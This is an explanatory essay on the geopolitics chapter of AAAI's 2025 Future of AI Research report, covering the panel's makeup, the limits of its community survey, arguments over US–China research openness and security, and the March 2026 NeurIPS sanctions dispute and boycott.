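# The Geopolitics Chapter of AAAI's 2025 Report on the Future of AI Research

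## How the report was written and who took part, 2024 to March 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report called *Future of AI Research*. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then finishing a term as the society's president, wrote it with 24 other researchers. Most of its 17 chapters are about the research itself or the conditions under which people do it, including how AI systems reason, how to test them, what hardware they need and what role universities still have. The last chapter, "Geopolitical Aspects & Implications of AI", begins on page 83 and is about relations between states. Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), an interview with AAAI's executive director Meredith Ellison, describes the chapter's subject as the way AI shapes global competition, national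 security and international policy.

### AAAI and its presidential panels

AAAI says it aims to advance the scientific understanding of thought and intelligent behaviour and of how machines can embody them. It began in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2007. It publishes a magazine and conference proceedings and runs one of the field's largest conferences, which drew 10,000 people to Singapore in 2026.

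A presidential panel is a group of researchers whom AAAI's president asks to study a broad question about AI. The precedent is the 2008–2009 panel, chaired by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, which considered the long-term effects of AI on society, including a possible loss of human control over computer systems. Seven of its members, including both chairs, returned for the 2025 panel.

In the introduction to AAAI (2025), Rossi, who chaired the new panel, gave several reasons for it. Research increasingly depended on large amounts of specialised hardware, and more and more researchers worked for companies, where such hardware was easier to get. The growing number of papers was straining peer review, in which researchers check one another's work before publication. Contradictory news coverage left readers unsure what AI could do. Finally, Rossi wrote that companies and countries were competing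 fiercely to lead in AI, and that their rivalry might affect access to research results and infrastructure as well as efforts at global governance. Rossi saw this as a reason for international cooperation in AI research, taking a position on geopolitics some 75 pages before the chapter on it.

In May 2026, Ellison attributed the report's timing to renewed media interest in AI, telling Association Adviser that it seemed a good moment to point out how much research remained to be done.

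### The rivalry in early 2025

The most important contest was between the United States and China. Washington's main instrument was export controls, laws that limit which goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreign countries or persons. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes the purpose of such controls as containing China's growing technological strength, while China pushes AI into every sector from education to government. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, the political scientist Ian Bremmer also saw the American approach as containment, according to Digital Watch's *Can National Security Keep Up with AI?*. Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy, said there that China was concentrating on applications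 of AI and avoiding direct rivalry. A US presidential proclamation of May 2020, still in force in early 2025, barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain ties to China's military from entering the country to study or do research. *The AI Community Splinters*, an article that DeepLearning.AI published some years earlier, had urged governments to heed calls from leading AI organisations to make visas easier to get. Chinese research still grew despite these restrictions. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI papers at under 5% in 2000 and nearly 36% by 2025, more than any other country or bloc, though the study did not examine whether a larger share of papers brings strategic power. The two countries' researchers had also been drifting apart since the 2000s, according to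 *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), so the chip rules of 2022 cannot have started the process.

### Drafting the report

Rossi and Ellison began by discussing possible topics and members. Once the panel was formed, it agreed on the key areas with them and brought in more experts. Work ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online. All the members joined a monthly call, each chapter's team held additional calls, and there was one full-day meeting in person in January 2025. Rossi announced the report at AAAI's 2025 conference. Lucy Smith (2025) covered the announcement in *Report on the future of AI research*, published on the news site AIhub on 7 March.

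Details in the text show when the members were writing. Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the chapter on AI agents, refer to "late 2024" as the present. Henry Kautz's chapter on factuality cites a web page retrieved on 8 February 2025. The chapter on reasoning cites the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released that January. So the panel was still making changes a few weeks before publication, and its work spanned the change of US administration on 20 January. This matters much more for the chapter on geopolitics than for one on cognitive science, since government policy can change within weeks and the panel had only until March to take account of it.

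Every chapter starts with its main takeaways, then covers context and history, the current state and trends, and research challenges, and ends with about a page of "community opinion" drawn from a survey. The sixteen chapters before the one on geopolitics are four to seven pages each, including references. Rossi wanted a non-technical text that policy makers, funding agencies and journalists could read, and the panel wrote one. A chapter of this kind can set out a position and sketch its history, but it has little room for data or for answering objections at length.

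AAAI also stated in a disclaimer that the findings are the opinions of the panel's members and do not represent those of their institutions or companies. Several members worked for IBM, Microsoft or Sony, which do business across borders and have their own interests in trade rules. The report's views on geopolitics should not be cited as those companies' policy.

Ellison said in 2026 that some chapters were "not yet written", and AAAI planned to add to the report in the following months.

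### Who wrote the geopolitics chapter

Published accounts differ on the size of the panel. Smith counted 24 researchers, while Underline's *The Future of AI Research*, the page for a series of webinars about the report, gives 25. The difference is Rossi, who invited 24 people and chaired the group herself. AAAI's list of members has 25 names, with Rossi's at the top.

AAAI lists fifteen more people who helped with particular chapters, but none worked on geopolitics. Three worked on hardware, three on AI for social good, three on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across many tasks), two on agents, two on cognitive science, one on sustainability and one on research beyond the AI community. Panel members, all of whom Rossi had chosen as experienced AI researchers, therefore drafted the geopolitics chapter. The list of contributors includes no outside specialist in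 international relations or trade law.

It is harder to establish which members drafted the geopolitics chapter. AAAI names chairs at the head of each chapter; factuality had one, agents two and reasoning three. The membership list gives affiliations but not chapter assignments. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* identified Rodney Brooks and Kautz as the chairs of two other chapters but named nobody for geopolitics. The chair or chairs of the geopolitics chapter remain unconfirmed, and the members' known interests would be a poor basis for guessing.

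Counting companies by their home country, 16 of the 25 members worked for American organisations, six for European universities and one for a Canadian university. The other two were Jihie Kim of Dongguk University in South Korea and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research in Japan. Two of the 15 contributors worked in Asia, one in India and one in Singapore. Neither list includes anyone at an institution in China.

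The panel members' affiliations do not show where they were born or trained, and members may well have taught Chinese students or written papers with colleagues in Beijing. There is also no sign that AAAI kept Chinese institutions out. Rossi described the group as "very diverse" but did not explain how she weighed nationality or region, if she did at all.

Still, no panel member held a listed post in the Chinese research system at the time, and that absence matters more for this chapter than for the other sixteen. A researcher in Shanghai and one in Oregon would probably write much the same history of automated reasoning, but they might describe export controls differently, because the controls limit what the first can buy and what the second can send abroad. By affiliation, nearly two thirds of the panel were on the US side of the rivalry and none were on the Chinese side, though members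 could follow Chinese research through its publications, as the citation of DeepSeek shows.

### The community survey

Rossi also wanted the opinion of the wider AAAI community, so Ellison and the society's office staff prepared and sent out a survey on the report's topics. It drew 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Of all respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. Most named AI as one of their primary fields, though some came from neuroscience, medicine, philosophy, political science or economics. Almost all (95%) said they were interested in multidisciplinary research.

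By region, the respondents were somewhat more spread out than the people who wrote the report:

| Region | Panel (25 people) | Contributors (15 people) | Survey (475 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 68% | 73% | 53% |
| Europe | 24% | 13% | 19% |
| Asia | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Elsewhere or not stated | 0% | 0% | about 8% |

These 475 people chose to reply, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers. Rossi's introduction does not include the number of people who received the questionnaire, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. The respondents are few compared with the 10,000 people who attended the society's conference a year later.

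Even fewer people answered the questions on any single topic, because respondents chose which topics to cover. Slightly over 55% of them, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. AAAI doesn't give the share for agents, but it can be estimated from the nine percentages in that chapter's summary. Eight of them match whole numbers of people out of 167 (68.86% is 115 people, 54.49% is 91), so probably about 167 people answered, or 35% of the sample. When a chapter reports that some percentage of the community holds a view, the figure may describe only the people who picked that topic, who are likely to be those who care about it. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said that reasoning was relevant to their own research.

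The panel also interpreted the answers as it reported them. Only 37.4% of those who took the reasoning questions thought a process must guarantee correctness to count as reasoning. The chapter's three chairs commented that the field might need to better communicate the importance and success of formal methods, which provide such guarantees. That is a fair opinion for specialists to hold, but it is about the respondents, and readers of any "community opinion" page have to separate the panel's comments from the respondents' answers.

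The most awkward gap for geopolitics is China. Rossi's introduction gives a figure for Asia as a whole, 20% of the 475 respondents, or 95 people, but none for China alone. Even if all 95 worked in China, which is very unlikely, their share of the sample would be far below the nearly 36% of the world's AI papers that *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* attributes to China. People and papers are different units, so the comparison is rough, but it clearly suggests that China was underrepresented. North America and Europe supplied 72% of the respondents. Unless the people who picked the geopolitics questions were very unlike the rest, their answers mostly reflect how the rivalry looked from those two continents.

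## What the chapter argues about rivalry and open research

No full copy or reliable quotation of the geopolitics chapter was found, so this paragraph relies on Rossi's introduction to AAAI's report and omits the chapter's own claims and survey results. In two sentences, Rossi argues that companies and countries compete fiercely over AI, that their rivalry may affect both access to research and global governance, and that AI research and innovation therefore need international cooperation. Rossi (2025), in *The Presidential Panel 2025 on the Future of AI Research*, repeated the passage almost word for word on a business website.

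### From rivalry to cooperation

Companies and countries do compete, but Rossi groups them together even though they restrict access for different reasons. A company that keeps a model secret keeps it from domestic competitors as well as foreign ones, and no agreement between the United States and China would change that. International cooperation can only help with restrictions that exist because of rivalry between countries.

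Rossi was being cautious when she wrote that rivalry "may" affect access, since restrictions were already in place by early 2025. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomacy over military force, reports that, in addition to the chip controls, the US Department of Energy barred researchers it funded from working with colleagues at a growing list of Chinese institutions.

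The premise about governance is less certain. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* supports it, concluding that the split of AI research into American and Chinese spheres can threaten global regulation, and that countries working with both might serve as bridges. But the study measures collaboration and knowledge exchange, so its conclusion about regulation is an inference.

Recent history suggests that research ties and diplomacy are loosely connected at best. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. Yet AI became a topic for a meeting between the two presidents only in 2023, and their governments held their first dedicated talks on it in May 2024. That November, after joint research had been shrinking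 for several years, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Years of close research ties had thus produced very little joint governance, and the two countries still reached an agreement while those ties were weakening. One narrow agreement isn't much evidence, but it counts against assuming that research cooperation and diplomacy rise and fall together.

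Even if Rossi is right on all three points, it doesn't follow that countries need to cooperate, because a government that fears losing access can also try to do without it. China has been trying to do this for about two decades under the slogan "indigenous innovation", and the Quincy Institute finds its choices "not entirely unreasonable" given American controls. Rossi also needs the premise that the benefits of cooperation would outweigh its drawbacks and that rivals could be trusted, or made, to keep to it, but the introduction doesn't supply it.

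That premise is easier or harder to defend depending on what "cooperation" means. Bucknall and colleagues use the word for both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, several parties state a common goal and pursue it separately, as 27 countries and the EU did when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul. In collaboration, they do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested models. A government could accept a good deal of coordination with a rival without letting anyone into its laboratories. Rossi wrote of cooperation in "research and innovation", which sounds more like collaboration, the riskier of the two.

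### What kind of openness

Among forms of openness, the argument applies least to published papers, which people in other countries can read without any cooperation. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese researchers still cite and build on American AI research, even though they write far fewer AI papers with Americans than they used to. American access to Chinese research may be getting worse, though more because of language than a lack of agreements between the two countries. Chinese scientists increasingly publish in domestic journals, most of which are in Chinese.

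Much the same is true of code, although export rules can apply to software. The US Commerce Control List, which researchers may have to consult before working with foreign partners, includes encryption programs. Testing tools are an easier case. The UK's AI safety institute built Inspect, a Singaporean foundation built Project Moonshot, and an international network of safety institutes used both in a trial exercise. Bucknall and colleagues think such tools probably reveal nothing sensitive about a country's infrastructure. They also point out that neither tool was a product of international cooperation, although other countries could use both.

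Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are different because anyone who has them can run and retrain the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Releasing weights may be good for research, but it also gives every rival a working system at once, and Rossi's premises give no reason to think that trade worthwhile. Bucknall and colleagues propose that countries cooperate on keeping weights safe. Countries could develop common security standards and ways for outsiders to confirm that a company meets them without seeing the weights, similar to how inspectors check nuclear sites. This cooperation would help keep weights closed, so an argument for international cooperation isn't automatically an argument for open research.

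Rivalry restricts access most in joint projects, where partners share unfinished results, data and practical know-how that never reach a journal. Politicians can also find these projects easily. The Quincy Institute recounts that Georgia Tech ended several agreements with Chinese universities under federal pressure. Rossi's argument is most likely to hold for joint projects, because downloading published work doesn't give researchers a working relationship.

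Conference participation falls somewhere between papers and projects. The proceedings are public, but Ellison told Association Adviser that the in-depth conversations through which authors improve their work "just don't take place virtually". As a conference organiser, Ellison has an obvious interest in that being true, though most researchers would probably agree. *AI research is getting harder to separate from geopolitics* (2026) was written after a dispute over who could take part in NeurIPS, another very large AI conference. It reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on US–China relations, thinks attracting Chinese researchers to NeurIPS serves American interests. Some American officials would rather the two countries' scientists worked apart.

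### The security objection

Rossi's introduction does not answer those officials' argument. In 2024 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *CCP on the Quad*, which includes case studies of six universities. In a passage quoted by the Quincy Institute, which disagrees with the committee, it says that academic cooperation conceals "a sophisticated system for transferring critical U.S. technologies and expertise" to China. The committee says the recipients include blacklisted organisations linked to China's defence and security apparatus.

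The reasoning depends on military-civil fusion, the Chinese strategy of joining civilian research to military development. If a civilian laboratory may pass its results to the army, an American co-author cannot judge a project's risk from its stated purpose. The problem is worse in AI because its methods are so general. A better way of recognising objects in photographs can help sort holiday pictures or identify military targets, and the paper describing it may not mention either use.

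Even research on safety is not exempt. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It was a safety technique, and it also made models perform better. They describe four ways in which working with a rival on safety could go wrong:

- The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere.
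- It might help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It might expose secrets about some other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It might give a hostile partner the chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system.

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, also found evidence of abuse when it examined foreign influence on American basic research in 2019. According to a summary carried by CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, there were cases of coercion, deception and theft of intellectual property, and the problem seemed to be getting worse. JASON admitted that its picture was incomplete. The incidents it found and the committee's six case studies show that unwanted transfers happen, but not how often, or how much China's armed forces gained.

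The strength of the objection depends largely on what the rival would have lacked without the exchange. That is hardly anything if the exchange is a paper anyone can read, but it may be a lot if it involves unpublished data or a year spent beside someone who knows how to make a difficult experiment work. The objection is therefore strong against joint projects in sensitive fields but weak against publishing or reading papers, where restrictions would generally be easier to evade.

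Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998, shows how hard it can be to work out who gains from open research. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. An American company paid for the work, and researchers everywhere adopted the design and benefited from it. But the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. Someone worried about technology transfer and someone who favours open exchange could both fairly cite this laboratory as evidence.

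The Quincy Institute replies that the danger is probably exaggerated, because Chinese science kept advancing while collaboration with the United States declined. This suggests that much of the progress is home-grown, though China might have advanced even faster with more American help. The institute also notes that papers often take years to appear, so recent figures partly reflect ties from before the decline.

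### Protecting only the sensitive work

Most defenders of openness accept some restrictions but disagree about how broad they should be. JASON had concerns but concluded that existing rules on ethics and disclosure could address them, and it opposed closing off whole areas of basic research. The Quincy Institute proposes "smart openness", which would firmly protect sensitive fields and leave the rest open. It would build on the science agreement that the United States and China renewed in December 2024, which requires reciprocity, closer oversight of project data and a binding way to settle disputes.

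It is difficult to define which AI research should be restricted. Remco Zwetsloot, then a researcher at CSET, criticized proposals for broad bans on particular fields, saying agencies "would have to define what they mean by AI", which is very hard for a set of methods used across so many sciences and industries. This is just as much of a problem for a narrow list of sensitive AI topics, which needs an even finer definition.

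It's much easier to check where someone studied than to decide whether their thesis counts as AI, so governments can list institutions instead of subjects. The 2020 proclamation on Chinese students works this way, and the Quincy Institute says it put seven universities with defence links off limits. But such a list also catches harmless work at listed universities, and it misses dangerous work elsewhere, which will be common if military-civil fusion reaches as far as the House committee believes.

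Enforcement can also do damage. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. According to the Quincy Institute, it often pursued minor errors in grant paperwork, with no proven theft, and left many Chinese and Chinese-American scientists afraid of surveillance even after investigators had cleared them. This is a problem for JASON's remedy, disclosure, which protects research only when people report their foreign ties honestly. They are less likely to do so if a mistake on a form can lead to an FBI investigation.

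JASON's confidence in the existing rules also predates the chip controls and the latest generation of AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues take no position on whether current safeguards are enough, but warn that measures adequate for a technology nobody considers sensitive may fail once its importance for security becomes clear. Targeted protection depends on choosing the right things to protect, but it still looks better than a general ban, which gives up far more research for an uncertain gain in security.

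### What contact reveals about a rival

Contact also lets a country see what its rival is doing, an argument the Quincy Institute relies on heavily. Papers with at least one Chinese author now make up almost 30% of the world's scientific output, nearly twice the American share, so if the United States cuts its ties, it loses sight of a large part of frontier research. Joint work on earthquakes gave American scientists some insight into China's ability to collect data, and joint work in materials science helped them judge how advanced Chinese laboratories were.

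This reply fits poorly with the claim that collaboration gives China little it could not get from published papers. If Americans learn things from working beside Chinese colleagues that they could never learn from reading, their Chinese colleagues must also learn such things from them. To be consistent, a defender of collaboration has to argue that knowledge flows in both directions and that the United States gains at least as much as it loses. That argument was hard to make when China was far behind, but it gets easier as China catches up, so the institute is right to focus on China's rise. However, its evidence that China leads in the most-cited research comes mainly from physics, chemistry and materials science, so it is weaker evidence about AI.

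Knowledge also moves with people, who don't always return home. Zwetsloot found that over 90% of the Chinese students who earned AI-related doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. For those graduates, at least, openness brought expertise into the country that was supposedly losing it. That finding is several years old, however, and the Quincy Institute reports that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there. The two findings cover different groups, so both may be right, but the earlier rate of staying may no longer hold.

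### Safety research between rivals

Even governments that distrust each other have reasons to work together on safety. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited from fewer Soviet accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

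Bucknall and colleagues looked for parts of AI safety with the same features. They judged two of their four candidates less difficult than the others. One is research on verification, meaning technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Checking a claim doesn't require learning everything about a system, so the parties can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a partner who helps to write the checking software might hide a way to cheat. They suggest developing such software in public and paying people to find its flaws.

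The other easier area is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for reporting one. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals little. Writing them can still become a contest, since governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests.

Cooperating on shared infrastructure is harder, because a partner could use the common computing resources to cause harm or could tamper with them. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are also harder. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, may require the information that a government most wants to keep from its rivals. The paper does not rule out cooperation in either area.

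This is the most convincing answer to the security objection, mostly because it claims the least, but it has gaps. The 22 contributors compared risks and left the benefits of cooperation in each area for later work, so the paper does not yet show that cooperation in the lower-risk areas is worthwhile. All of them listed affiliations in Europe or North America, and Chinese officials might assess the risks of an inspection differently. A joint standard for reporting incidents is also much narrower than the general cooperation in research and innovation that Rossi called for. A government could accept all the paper's recommendations and continue to restrict students, chips and joint laboratories.

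### How much the survey can show

The closest published evidence on whether AI researchers at large share Rossi's view is in AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, where 60.6% of community survey respondents chose regulation as a key way to make AI safer. Most of the percentages on that page fit a group of 160 people. The result shows some support for rules, but a person can want strict national laws without wanting to negotiate with another country.

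Any such percentage has a sampling error, the amount by which a random sample is likely to differ from the whole population by chance. The usual formula for the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number who replied. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split (p = 0.5). For all 475 respondents, the widest margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/475), or about 4.5 percentage points either way. If only 31% of them answered a topic's questions, as happened with embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical bodies), n falls to about 147 and the margin grows to about 8 points. A reported majority of 55% could then be a minority in the wider community.

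The formula does not account for self-selection. If half of AI researchers favoured closer cooperation with China, and they were one and a half times as likely as the rest to choose the geopolitics questions, the survey would show 60% in favour, an error of 10 points. Sending the questionnaire to ten times as many people would reduce the sampling error but would not reduce this bias. The embodied AI chapter includes a warning about the problem. It is likely to be worse for geopolitics, where the people with most at stake may have strong reasons either to speak up or to keep quiet. For example, a Chinese researcher in the United States who remembers the China Initiative might well skip the questions.

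## Reception and what happened to collaboration, 2025 to 2026

Most of the attention to AAAI's report went to a survey result about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has little to do with relations between states. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" (training larger models with more data and computing power) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Gizmodo's headline featured similar doubts, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, cited the figure in June 2025. The respondents answered before March 2025, so they were judging systems that are now far out of date.

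The video discussions that followed AAAI's report also began with AGI. Rossi moderated the first session, with Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and AIhub posted it on 12 December 2025. The series covers only selected chapters, so it may never include a session on geopolitics. Published responses to the geopolitics chapter are hard to find.

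There is much more evidence on the chapter's subject. Since March 2025 a dispute over sanctions has shaken the field's best-known conference, and several research groups have measured how far American and Chinese researchers have moved apart. Nothing suggests that the chapter influenced any of this.

### The NeurIPS rule of March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) belongs to a foundation in San Diego. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published that year's conference handbook, which had a new passage on who could submit papers. The passage said the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to organisations under US sanctions. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The legal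 reason was that the foundation is subject to US law. When researchers objected, the organisers at first defended the rule as "about legal requirements that apply to the NeurIPS Foundation" and said they were seeking legal advice.

For four days, NeurIPS used US lists meant for trade and investment to decide who could submit a paper. Its handbook linked to a database that covered several US lists of foreign organisations, according to *AI research is getting harder to separate from geopolitics*, even though the broader lists restrict business and contain no rules about academic publishing or conferences. The lists have different legal effects. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN list, which the Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The Commerce Department's entity list mainly controls exports, and another list names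 companies with alleged ties to China's military.

The change would have shut out researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present work at NeurIPS. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also named the chipmaker SMIC, and The Wire China named the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The database also included organisations in Russia and Iran. The Wire China understood the ban to extend to collaborators. If so, a university researcher in any country could have had a paper excluded because one co-author worked at Huawei.

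NeurIPS relied heavily on its Chinese participants. The Economist found that roughly half of the papers at the 2025 conference came from researchers with a Chinese academic background. Tsinghua University in Beijing appeared on 390 papers, more than any other institution, and researchers at Alibaba won one of the best-paper awards. When turning down a role in the 2026 review process, Yuliang Xiu of Westlake University pointed out that some of the sanctioned companies had sponsored the conference in earlier years.

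### The boycott and the reversal

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it until the rule changed. A day later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large federation with government ties, stopped accepting applications to fund travel to NeurIPS. It promised the funds to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing researchers for future funding. CAST complained that the organisers had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

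Researchers outside China also objected. At least six people publicly refused to serve as area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of papers. One was Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had served every year since 2020 and asked why no other major machine-learning conference had such a policy. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review any papers.

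NeurIPS withdrew the rule on 27 March. Its home page, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), still carried the explanation in late November. The organisers wrote that they had linked to a government tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required them to follow. They blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, said they had never meant to go beyond their legal duties, and apologised.

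The replacement rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars papers only from those on the SDN list and from any person or institution that NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier restrictions had also covered only the SDN list, so in substance the conference returned to its old practice. NeurIPS says that its policy matches those of ACM and IEEE, two large professional societies that publish computer science. The corrected text wrongly places the office that keeps the list in the State Department, when it belongs to the Treasury. NeurIPS (2026) still pointed authors to this rule in its handbook in late November.

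It is unclear whether the boycott forced the reversal. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blogger's analysis, argues that China had leverage, and the timing fits, because the apology came a day after CAST's announcement. NeurIPS's account of an honest mistake is also believable, since foundations often leave sanctions to lawyers, who have reason to be cautious. The two explanations are compatible. The organisers may have made a real error and then corrected it within days rather than months because so many people were refusing to work for them.

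Even the narrower rule rests on a debatable reading of the law. In 2004 the Treasury office dropped a ruling that would have made journals ask permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, that allowed IEEE's journals to keep reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Peer review is therefore not always a forbidden service. But the 2004 decision was about embargoed countries, so it doesn't settle what NeurIPS may do for the particular people and organisations on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested that the handbook could at least tell researchers whether the organisers had asked the Treasury for an exemption, and was also open to moving conferences out of the United States. The main 2026 meeting was already going to be in Sydney, but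 the rule still applied because it depends on where the foundation is legally based.

The dispute points to a further drawback of listing institutions instead of subjects, because a list that is easy to check is also easy to misapply. An organiser can search an export list and apply it to peer review in an afternoon, even if no official has decided that peer review is a danger. A computer science professor at an American public university described the same habit to The Wire China: "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side." In this case rivalry did limit access to research, as Rossi worried it might, but the immediate cause was an organisation's guess about what its government wanted.

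### After the apology

Weeks after the reversal, CAST was still refusing to count papers from NeurIPS 2026, according to The Wire China. One Chinese researcher, a former area chair, said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. The researcher also said national scientific bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive.

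Chinese participation did not collapse altogether. In late November, the conference's home page listed organising committee members from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. But the committee list is weak evidence of how many of the thousands of ordinary authors were Chinese. The conference was due to open in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and a count of its papers by country would be much better evidence.

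The 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Bremen in August, gives some idea of how much official disapproval matters to Chinese researchers. In the months before it, the China Computer Federation, whose conference grades Chinese universities use in promotions, lowered IJCAI from A to B. Chinese researchers still submitted over 4,000 papers, more than 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of the event by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The review concludes that people had overestimated the influence of the grades. That is probably too strong, because the review gives no earlier figure for comparison. A lower grade is also a much milder signal than a national body's call for a boycott.

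China had the most registered participants at the Bremen conference, 669 against Germany's 667, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers there than that number would suggest. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the gap to strict officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who refused many visas. None of this involved American sanctions, but a visa refusal can keep a researcher out of a conference as effectively as a rule about submissions. The organisers of the 2027 conference, in Kyoto, are considering changes to the programme to help more Chinese researchers take part.

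### Counting joint papers

A single dispute can't show a trend, and for that researchers usually count papers with authors in both countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the broadest recent study of this kind in the journal *Science and Public Policy*. They took 1.4 million AI publications from the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, and treated the countries as points in a network, joined whenever their researchers wrote a paper together. They divided the years from 2000 to 2025 into four phases:

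| Years | Phase |
|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | A network led by Western countries |
| 2010–2016 | China's rise, with two centres emerging |
| 2017–2021 | Peak collaboration, under geopolitical strain |
| 2022–2025 | "Strategic bifurcation", or a split into two camps |

Zhang and colleagues found that China now publishes the most, but the United States keeps more structural influence in the network. Zhang told The Wire China that a cluster is forming around each country and that their AI partnership peaked in 2019. That peak came before the phase that Zhang and colleagues call bifurcation, and it is further evidence that the chip controls did not start the split.

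Other counts seem to conflict with this. Stanford's 2023 AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), found that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. An analysis by the research technology company Digital Science, announced in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the UK and the EU.

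Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Suppose two countries write 1,000 joint papers in a year when one of them publishes 20,000 papers in total, and 1,200 some years later when it publishes 40,000. The number of joint papers has risen by a fifth, but their share of that country's output has fallen from 5% to 3%. Each country could still be the other's largest partner. Headlines reporting growth and headlines reporting decoupling can therefore both be accurate.

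*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* uses a third measure, designed to remove the effect of size. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52, but those 52 were nearly 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while Italy's 198 were about 5% of its own. To compare such ties fairly, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel built a random version of the world's collaboration network, in which each country keeps, on average, its number of partners and its total of joint papers. For each pair of countries they then calculated a z-score:

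z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation of the random networks

A score above 2 means that two countries collaborate markedly more than their size would predict. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The score for China and the United States was below 2. Their joint output had grown since 2000, but more slowly than the random network predicted, and the gap had widened.

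The results for other countries are hard to fit into two blocs. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Poland moved the other way, which is not what Taiwan's diplomacy, at least, would suggest. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both. The data on joint papers end in 2021, so these patterns may have changed since the chip controls.

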